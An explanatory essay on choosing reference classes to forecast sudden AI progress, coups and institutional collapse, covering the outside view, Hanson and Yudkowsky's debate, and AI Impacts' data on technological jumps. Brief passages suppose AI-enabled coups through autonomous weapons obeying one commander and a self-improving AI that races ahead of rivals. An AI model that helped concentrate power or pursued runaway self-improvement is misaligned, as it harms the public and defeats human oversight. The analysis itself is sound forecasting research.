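# Choosing reference classes for forecasts of sudden AI progress, seizures of power and institutional collapse

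## Base rates, reference classes and the events in question

Reference class forecasting estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened in similar cases. The forecaster must first decide which past cases count as similar, and two people who agree on every historical fact can reach very different probabilities if they choose different cases. Forecasts of sudden advances in artificial intelligence (AI), seizures of power and state collapse all depend on this choice.

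In an October 2020 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Tim Liptrot estimated the chance of a coup in a rich, centuries-old presidential democracy. The estimate was about 0.3% when the comparison was with long-lived democracies such as New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and about 3% when it was with presidential democracies. These are informal estimates with no dataset behind them, and Liptrot didn't say what period they cover, though they make most sense as chances per year. Both comparisons are defensible, but neither group closely matches the country in question. Coups are rare in old democracies and more common in presidential systems, but the old democracies on Liptrot's list almost never have a legislature or judiciary divided against the government, and very few presidential systems are centuries old.

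A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the event to base its starting probability on. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that class, per case, per year or per another stated unit. *Exposure* is the denominator of the base rate, which may be a number of calendar years, data points or country-years (one country observed for one year), or an amount of progress. Three coups in 100 country-years give a base rate ten times higher than the same number in 1,000.

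A forecaster takes the *outside view* by predicting from the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* by predicting from the causes and details of the case at hand. *People can take the outside view* (Kelly and Simmons, 2015) summarizes the two as the questions "What usually happens?" and "What will happen this time?"

### Where the outside view comes from

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information about a case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information about similar cases, such as how novels sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that this is one reason plans run late. A building opens on time only if no delivery slips, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and a planner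 who considers the details one at a time tends to miss that. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "internal approach" and recommended an "external" one, in which the planner starts from how long such projects usually take. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the internal approach the "inside view".

Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report gave experts a five-step procedure for combining their impressions with the record: choose a reference class, estimate the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then move the estimate towards the class average, moving it further when predictability is lower. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000, and believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. That 80%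 gives a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the score were zero, the editor should forecast 4,000 for every book of that type, however good it looked.

The fourth step is hard to apply to an AI-driven seizure of power, because no forecast of one has yet proved right or wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called some problems "essentially unique", such as predicting when a cure for leukemia will be found, and thought experts on these had only information about the particular case to go on. They also granted that their procedure would almost never predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before, but replied that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That is a good answer for a publisher with many books, but a weaker one where missing a single exception would do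 more harm than all the false alarms together. Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving a probability instead of a best guess, because a forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe stays close to the historical record and may still justify precautions.

Kahneman's favorite illustration came from his own work on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel in 1976, according to the account that *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) reports that each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on,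 took eight more years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used. The expert had both forecasts in mind but had not connected them until someone asked. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke". He defended the method on the more modest grounds that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reduced the procedure to three steps:

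1. Identify a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

British transport officials and the Treasury adopted reference class forecasting for large projects in 2004. It suits railways well because planners can draw on many past projects, whose costs exceeded forecasts by 44.7% on average. AI forecasts can face two problems that Flyvbjerg conceded. The outside view, on which the method relies, may fail for outcomes outside all historical precedent, and a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar.

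### The reference class problem

Flyvbjerg's first step raises an old problem. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the outcome of interest can have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, named this the problem of the reference class and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who define probability in other ways also face the problem.

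A narrower reference class contains more similar cases but fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky considered three classes for forecasting a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels is large but very mixed. Books by the same author are the natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's sales fall outside their range. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. In the coup example, Reichenbach's advice leads to the class of old presidential democracies, which is nearly empty. A forecaster can't work out its base rate from those of the two broader classes, because rates of 0.3% among old democracies and 3% among presidential ones are compatible with almost any rate among countries that are both. Age is also an awkward criterion. If a country qualifies as an old democracy by having gone centuries without a coup, its record up to that point is coup-free by definition,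 and only the years since it qualified are evidence.

Forecasters also disagree about which cases belong in a reference class. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a LessWrong post, lists some cases that a class of stable democracies must either include or exclude. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. France changed its regime by quasi-legal means in 1958, and South Korea's president attempted martial law in 2024. A few decisions about such cases can change a small base rate a lot. People on the forum call these disputes "reference-class tennis". The term "outside view" is now used so loosely that some people would replace it with more precise terms, according to LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*.

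The choice of reference class matters more for some forecasts than for others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that no class is ever clearly correct, but that this hardly matters for car insurance, where the choice of past drivers might shift the estimate by 20%. They think human extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that no class can give it a probability. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses classes that include earlier inventions, known extinction threats and the arrival of more intelligent species, and its starting probabilities of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

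A spread of more than a thousandfold seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. Freitas-Groff defends the exercise on the grounds that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it at least shows which class a person must rely on to get a high or low number. That defense works only if forecasters publish the whole range, rather than picking one class and reporting its base rate as the answer.

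### Turning a base rate into a forecast

Base rates usually come per year, while the question is more often about a decade or a lifetime. If an event has probability *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 0.3% a year, the chance of a coup within ten years is 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. At 3% a year, it is 26%. Over fifty years the chances are 14% and 78%, so a tenfold difference in yearly rates becomes a less than sixfold difference in probability. Someone who gives the two reference classes equal weight should convert each yearly rate to a fifty-year probability and then average the two, which gives 46%. Averaging the yearly rates before converting gives 56%, which is too high because it treats the country as if it had an intermediate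 rate that matches neither class.

Liptrot put the risk in Chile, a presidential democracy, at perhaps 25% for the five years from 1971 to 1976, citing inflation of 140% a year, a president elected with 36% of the vote and neighbors with long records of coup attempts. By the same formula, a base rate of 3% a year gives 14% over five years. The details about Chile therefore raised the probability by a factor of less than two, while the choice of reference class had changed it by a factor of ten.

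Other events do not come in yearly trials. They can arrive at any moment, and more than once. If they arrive at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one during a stretch *t* is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian finds five jumps in 100 years of some technology's record. Then *r* is 0.05 a year, and the chance of a jump in the next ten years is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or 39%. (Multiplying the rate by ten would give 50%, which is the expected number of jumps and not the chance of seeing one.) But *t* need not be calendar time. The historian might think that jumps come with progress and not with the passing of years. If the field now advances three times as fast as it did, ten calendar years contain thirty years of progress at the old pace, and the chance becomes 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or 78%. The record is the same in both calculations, and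 only the exposure differs.

Both formulas assume that the rate stays constant and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Coups fit the second assumption poorly because countries share technologies and ideologies, so a hundred country-years from one decade provide less information than a hundred independent trials. Some risks have no yearly rate. Freitas-Groff distinguished yearly risks from the risk attached to a single event, such as the chance that an invention ever causes a catastrophe. Putting a single-event risk into the yearly formula would count it again every year.

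### Jumps, seizures and collapses

A jump in capability, or *discontinuity*, is a departure from a past trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If scores on a test had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system adds 50, the jump is worth five years. Measuring jumps in years makes different technologies comparable. Kahneman and Tversky similarly advised comparing development projects by percentage of cost overrun, because absolute costs differ too much from one technology to the next.

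Seizures of power come in several forms. In a *coup attempt*, people within the state apparatus try, illegally and overtly, to unseat the chief executive; scholars keep several datasets of these. In a *self-coup*, a sitting leader makes a rapid, illegal grab for more power or a longer stay in office. *Incumbent takeover* is a broader category that covers any leader-driven expansion of power that removes checks, including slow ones. This breadth matters a good deal for rich democracies. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* cites Hitler, Putin, Orbán and Erdoğan as leaders who hollowed out electoral systems without deploying military force. A reference class made up only of military coups would exclude all four. An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure by one person or a small group that depends on control of advanced AI. *AI-enabled coups* describes one route, in which autonomous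 weapons replace human soldiers and obey a single commander.

Collapse is the failure of an institution or a whole state. The form with the longest statistical record is *instability onset*, which is the start of a civil war, an adverse regime change, or a genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) in a previously stable country. Collapse can happen without a coup, as when France's Third Republic fell during the invasion of 1940. But a successful coup may also count as an adverse regime change, so adding the base rates for coups and instability onset would count some events twice.

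It is tempting to let a jump in capability stand in for a jump in power. Narayanan and Kapoor resist this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they argue that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arrive when people deploy the technology. The link can fail in the other direction too. A president who already commands the security services may need only modest help from AI to escape the remaining checks, with no jump at all. A forecast of an AI-enabled coup therefore has to add up two paths:

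P(seizure) = P(jump) × P(seizure, given a jump) + P(no jump) × P(seizure, given no jump)

As an invented example, if a sudden jump in AI progress has a 40% chance of happening, and a seizure of power has a 5% chance with a jump and a 1% chance without one, the overall chance of a seizure is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 2.6%. The history of technology is relevant to the 40%, and the record of coups and takeovers is most directly relevant to the 1%. No past case provides the 5%, so a forecaster has to argue for it from one record or the other.

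## Which precedents people cite for advanced AI

No machine has yet taken over most of the work that people do, so forecasters look to past events that seem similar. They most often cite the farming and industrial revolutions, the evolution of human intelligence, and the spread of electricity. Forecasts based on these precedents differ widely on how fast change would happen and on whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else.

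### Farming, industry and the next growth mode

The economist Robin Hanson sees advanced AI as a likely cause of the next jump in the growth rate of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long had inferred the early output figures from the number of people alive, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the record better than one smoothly accelerating curve. The best accelerating curve had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his models.

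In Hanson's preferred version, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He used the growth of animal brains as the mode that preceded human economies, although brain size does not measure output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (brain size) |
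| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

To forecast the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would accelerate growth by about as much as one of the earlier transitions had. Dividing 6.3 years by 144, 152 and 246 gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. (The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. In this model it was still partway through a slow change to the industrial mode.)

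Hanson also forecast the timing by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry had already outlasted hunting and farming on that measure, so the next transition was overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition comes in 2072. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, gives a date of about 2075 and a new doubling time of a week to a month. But the article's current doubling time of 15 years and speed-up of 60 to 250 times would give three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time better.

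The forecast's weakest assumption is that the next transition will resemble two or three earlier ones. The forecast also depends on how the curves are fitted. Hanson's simpler model, which adds four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups. Its estimates range from under three weeks to four years for the next doubling time, and from 1963 to 2162 for the date of the transition.

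Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. But industry was already well established by 1900, so this did not test whether the method can predict a new growth mode. The underlying data are also poor. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had modeled the same history doubted that people learn more from elaborate mathematics than from verbal debate when the data are so bad.

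The choice of exposure matters even more. Hanson counted doublings of output instead of years, and suggested that a larger economy may produce more attempts to find a new way to grow. His table has two transitions between human economies in about 26 doublings. A century at the present pace contains nearly seven doublings, so at a constant rate the chance of a transition within it is 1 − *e*^(−0.52), or about 40%. If we count calendar years instead, two transitions in two million years give a chance of only 0.01% per century. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied explosive growth, argues more modestly that because growth has sped up greatly before, even someone who trusts no specific model has some reason to think it could again.

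Hanson singled out AI using a causal argument, since nothing in the growth record points to it in particular. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labor could speed up the whole economy, while one that transformed only manufacturing could not. He thought the most likely such innovation was brain emulation, a working software copy of a scanned human brain that a firm could duplicate like any other program.

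Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) also argues that early adopters gained less from each successive transition, partly because people became better at sharing information and partly because economies became more interdependent. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. That trend rests on very few cases. A reader objected that rivals could easily copy farming and industrial methods, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server.

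### The evolution of human intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, expects a much more concentrated change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed out that humans have about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees but far more than four times their practical power. Evolution also did not take much longer to make each improvement than it took to make the last. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

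Natural selection has no foresight, and its methods stayed much the same throughout this period, yet changes to the brain kept producing large gains. An AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer with every improvement. Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would either stall without human help or grow explosively, with only a narrow range of steady progress in between. The growth could happen inside a single project, over years or seconds.

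This reference class has only one member, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Cascades Cycles Insight*, where he also noted that evolution works very differently from human thought. He called his comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified" because selection pressure for greater intelligence was probably rising. The example is also subject to a selection effect. If intelligence almost never evolves, observers will exist only on the rare planets where it did, and they could mistakenly conclude that it evolves easily. The hardest step is applying evidence about evolution to engineering, since Yudkowsky granted that the difficulty of evolving a better mind and the difficulty of building one almost certainly follow different curves.

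Culture may also explain some of humanity's power. People with essentially unchanged brains produced all the technology in recorded history. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that much more would be possible if brains could improve too. Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that better tools and knowledge made modern people vastly more powerful than their prehistoric ancestors, so people who use AI as a tool may keep gaining power as it improves.

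### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning they are useful in most parts of an economy. Both changed almost everything, but over decades. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organized and trained their workers. If AI follows this pattern, a sudden advance in a laboratory will take years to spread, because companies must first build reliable products and their customers must then change how they work.

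Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that the number of users is a poor measure of adoption, in response to the obvious objection that people took up chatbots much faster than electricity. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also told critics that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and that a normal technology could still have large effects that nobody foresaw.

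They have since accepted a limit to the comparison. In late 2025 they wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it soon. So electricity is a guide to AI while people still have to build AI into their products and routines, but it can't show how long that will be the case.

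The comparison has another weakness when applied to seizures of power. The forty-year delay is how long a whole economy took to benefit, but a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents would only have to wait for its own security services to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on economy-wide adoption is therefore of little use for estimating how fast one determined organization can move.

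### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these precedents in blog posts that later became a book. Both thought machine intelligence could bring far faster growth than any in recorded history. Hanson compared it with earlier accelerations of the whole economy, so he expected many firms and countries to speed up together. Yudkowsky thought it was more like the origin of life or of human intelligence, when a new kind of process began to produce complex designs, and he expected one project to get far ahead of the others.

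Part of the dispute was about whether a past trend would continue once the conditions behind it changed. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The graph kept the same slope even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought that progress in chips should depend on how much thinking the engineers had done, and that engineers running on faster chips would do more of it each year. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months of the engineers' own time. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9 and the third 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe that speed would become infinite, only that progress should be faster than the old trend.

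He compared this with an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, growth rates from a period when human brains did all the research may not last once machines do it.

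Hanson replied that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories about distant events, and that people should rely on concepts that have already proved useful in familiar cases. He wrote about copied human brains partly because a great deal is already known about how humans work. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities, namely minds that are faster, larger or better designed. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output, so he doubted that adding more human-level workers would be the main effect. Hanson answered, in a comment on a draft, that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean it is negligible.

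Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect the old growth rates to change but little idea of how much, and he conceded that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions". Hanson's numbers are more precise than three transitions can justify. Neither set of precedents settles whether one project could get far ahead of the others, which depends on how quickly rivals can copy an advance. Researchers can study the speed of copying directly in the AI industry, without deciding whether AI is more like farming or the first living cell.

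### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky used the phrase "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) for arguments in which people answer one favorite reference class with another. Besides his own class and Hanson's, he discussed one from the LessWrong user taw, who had grouped the expected explosion in machine intelligence with past beliefs in the coming of a new world and put the success rate of those beliefs at 0%.

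Whatever happens, someone will be able to say the right class was obvious. Yudkowsky imagined people concluding that AI had been like the origin of life if one project took off, like agriculture if the economy accelerated, and like the prophecies of Daniel if nothing happened. Unlike the other two classes, Taw's measures how often prophets were right. It can't show how often the world is transformed, because it leaves out transformations that few people predicted, including farming and industry.

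Yudkowsky argued that reference classes work when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. In his example, a student planned to finish three assignments nine or ten days early but finished each only a day or two before the deadline. The student will probably finish the next one a day early, whatever the plan. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI differed from farming much more than one homework assignment differs from another. His own reference class fits no better, and he said he would rather give up analogy and make weak predictions by reasoning about causes.

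In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He thought the inside and outside views were two ends of a continuum, and that what mattered was how well grounded each person's concepts were. This is a fair point, since even forecasting next year from the past ten requires judging that nothing important has changed, though that is far easier to judge than anything about AI. Yudkowsky later argued that when everyone finds a different reference class obvious, the new case is probably too different from all of them. He admitted that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but thought they could at least break those models into parts and check each one.

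### Kokotajlo's case against the term "outside view"

In 2021 Kokotajlo argued that people interested in AI had begun to call almost anything an outside view. His examples included extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. People used both "outside view" and "inside view" to describe one well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

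Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people used the psychological evidence for the outside view to justify practices it does not show to be helpful, such as dismissing strange ideas or adding a few years to a forecast because one's friends seem too excited about AI. He wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using. He did not object to reference classes, but distinguished them from analogies, which involve fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, farming, human evolution and electricity are analogies for AI.

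Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied in the comments that he had seen little of this confusion, because people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant. He also questioned how much harm reference class tennis does. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, every political question has many possible reference classes and participants have to choose among them by intuition, yet base rates seem to help. Garfinkel added that people who forecast complicated social events only from their own causal theories often do very badly, so even a quite unreliable outside view can be an improvement.

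Some people had argued that AI would soon reach human level because computers had recently matched insects in computing power and intelligence. Garfinkel pointed out that Nick Bostrom, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had made similar comparisons in the 1990s or earlier, which suggested that people could easily see insect-level intelligence in a machine if they expected to find it. Another commenter replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip. Garfinkel accepted that it might have been, and that the old cases would count for less against a newer and more careful comparison. He used this reference class as a reason to check the argument and did not need a probability from it.

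Kokotajlo agreed with most of this and said that he objected to the label. Garfinkel conceded that having too many reference classes to choose from could be a much larger problem outside tournaments. It probably is for AI, where a forecaster might expect no change at all or an economy that doubles every two weeks, depending on the class chosen. The success of reference classes with political questions supports consulting them for AI but does little to justify trusting any one of them.

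### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed using several reference classes at once. A forecaster would weight each class by its relevance, combine the results, and then adjust for anything important the classes leave out. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, but would have good reason to adjust the forecast after eating a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

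Different reference classes often have different faults. In a forecast of whether a book would stay near the top of a bestseller list, *Combining Forecasts* found that the class with the most data was the least similar to the book. Averaging across the classes lets a forecaster use the large class without ignoring the more similar ones.

Weighting several reference classes also narrows disagreements. In an invented example, three classes give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 50% that one AI project will get decisively ahead. Someone who weights them 60%, 30% and 10% gets 7% overall, and someone who reverses the weights gets 32%. These answers differ by less than a factor of five, whereas they could have differed by a factor of fifty if each person had relied on a single class.

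The weights are still a matter of judgment, and people can add classes that favor their side or count the same evidence twice. For example, the industrial revolution could appear both as a growth mode and as an example of general-purpose technology. It helps to choose the classes and weights before working out the answer.

The final adjustment can go wrong too. Muehlhauser cited the speed of individual processors, which had risen for decades through several changes of hardware. Extrapolation would have continued the trend, but the trend broke down in 2004 because of energy use and heat. A reader suspected hindsight, but a researcher who looked into it found that the industry had warned of trouble in its technical roadmaps at about the right time. Engineers understood the cause but still misjudged the size of its effect. In the 2001 to 2005 editions, the industry projected speeds that proved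 much too high, although it called these figures targets, not predictions.

### From an analogy to a probability

One good precedent is enough to show that something is possible. The industrial revolution shows that world economic growth can speed up many times over, and human evolution shows that a fairly small change in brains can bring an enormous change in power. Electricity shows that a technology can take decades to transform the world. Precedents also suggest what to watch for in AI, such as how quickly rivals copy an advance, how much of the research AI does, and how long organizations take to reorganize around it.

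People choose precedents for their outcomes, so a precedent can't show how likely the same outcome is next time. Estimating a base rate also requires the cases that began in a similar way but had much smaller effects. Hanson himself, writing in IEEE Spectrum, named fire, writing, computers and plastics as great innovations that did not start a new growth mode. If AI belongs with great inventions in general, and not with the two or three that changed the growth rate, the starting probability that it will change the growth rate is much lower.

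## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tried to count sudden jumps in technology instead of relying on famous examples. Between about 2015 and 2020, its researchers collected historical data on 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, and measured how often progress ran far ahead of the earlier trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 that brought smaller or less certain jumps. These results give base rates from 0.1% to 32%, depending on what the jumps are counted against.

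### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then looked for ways to measure progress. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they could measure how much cotton a worker cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They preferred measures that had good data and seemed likely to contain a jump, and left out pointless ones such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They did not finish investigating about 50 of the suggestions.

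AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a jump in years. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how long the new progress would have taken at the trend's average past rate, then subtracted the time that had actually passed. They usually treated the trend as linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year). Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it has now reached 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

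The researchers subtracted the time that had passed, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump. They generally waited for the third point of a faster trend before accepting that it had begun, so it took two surprising advances in a row to change the rate of progress they expected.

AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster in 1493 than in 1492, a jump of 1,465 years. This jump was not classed as robust because there was hardly any record of earlier crossings, his crew had gained experience, and, unlike in 1492, he was aiming for the place he reached.

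In all, the researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
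| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
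| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Katja Grace wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that more work would probably correct many details, but that she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. The list contains fewer than ten independent cases, though, because four concern speed across the Atlantic, and two of those are telegraph cables laid eight years apart.

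Several famous inventions are missing from AI Impacts' list of jumps. American deaths from syphilis show no jump when penicillin arrived, because they were already falling fast before doctors could have used the drug widely. Whitney's cotton gin raised the amount of cotton each worker could clean by 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, but the data were too poor for AI Impacts to call the jump robust. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump at that point was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

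### Four base rates from one dataset

Grace reported the frequency of large robust jumps in four ways:

| Exposure | All trends | Trends with at least one such jump |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 32% | 100% |
| Years in a trend | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| New data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Total progress | 14% | 38% |

The 32% figure comes from 12 of 38 trends. It is the chance that a technology's record contains a large robust jump, however long the record is. The figure depends on what counts as a separate trend. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 12, because AI Impacts tracked the tallest structures in three ways. If we instead count broad areas of technology, nine of the 21 (43%) contain a large robust jump.

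The yearly rate is just as sensitive. The 0.1% is an average of each trend's own rate. AI Impacts also gave a rate of about 0.02% across all the years of all its trends, but warned that long ancient periods with poor data heavily influenced that figure.

A forecaster's estimate of the chance of a large robust jump on one measure of AI in the next ten years depends on whether they count years or data points. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 1%. But if developers will set fifty new records on that measure in ten years, and each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance is 1 − 0.986^50, or 51%. Calendar years are a poor unit for a fast-moving field because jumps come from new machines and methods, and such a field produces more of those each year. Data points are better in that respect, but their number depends on how often someone publishes a result, so a leaderboard can record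 fifty small improvements without fifty inventions behind them.

For a fast-moving field, the best measure is the share of total progress that came in jumps, because using it requires no guess about dates and it does not change if the whole field speeds up. In an average trend, 14% of all progress came in large robust jumps. So if we pick a level of performance at random from the range a technology has covered, there is roughly a 14% chance that the technology passed it during such a jump. This is close to what people often ask about AI, which is whether it will reach human level, or the level at which it can do most AI research, gradually or all at once.

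The definition of a large jump suits AI much less well. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a hundred-year jump means multiplying it by about 10^30, and a ten-year jump by about a thousand. Slow trends produce large jumps far more easily. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral was about four meters taller than the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. That made it about 300 years early, because record heights had risen by little more than a centimeter a year since 10,000 BC, though AI Impacts did not judge this jump robust. A three-year jump in AI might put one developer far ahead of its rivals, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

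### Nuclear weapons

In 1940 no explosive was twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, as Grace pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Chemical explosives had taken more than eleven centuries to go from about half the power of TNT to a little under twice. At that exponential rate, they would have needed about 7,000 more years to match the atomic bomb. A straight line through the same points gives nearly four million years, so the exact number of years means little for a jump this big.

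Grace suggested four possible reasons for the jump. The bomb used a new physical phenomenon, it had an enormous budget, it was already worth building on a huge scale by the time scientists understood that it was possible, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an online forum, makes the physical argument in more detail. There are only a few kinds of potential energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so engineers could not move gradually from one to the other. They also could not save money by starting with a weak or unreliable bomb.

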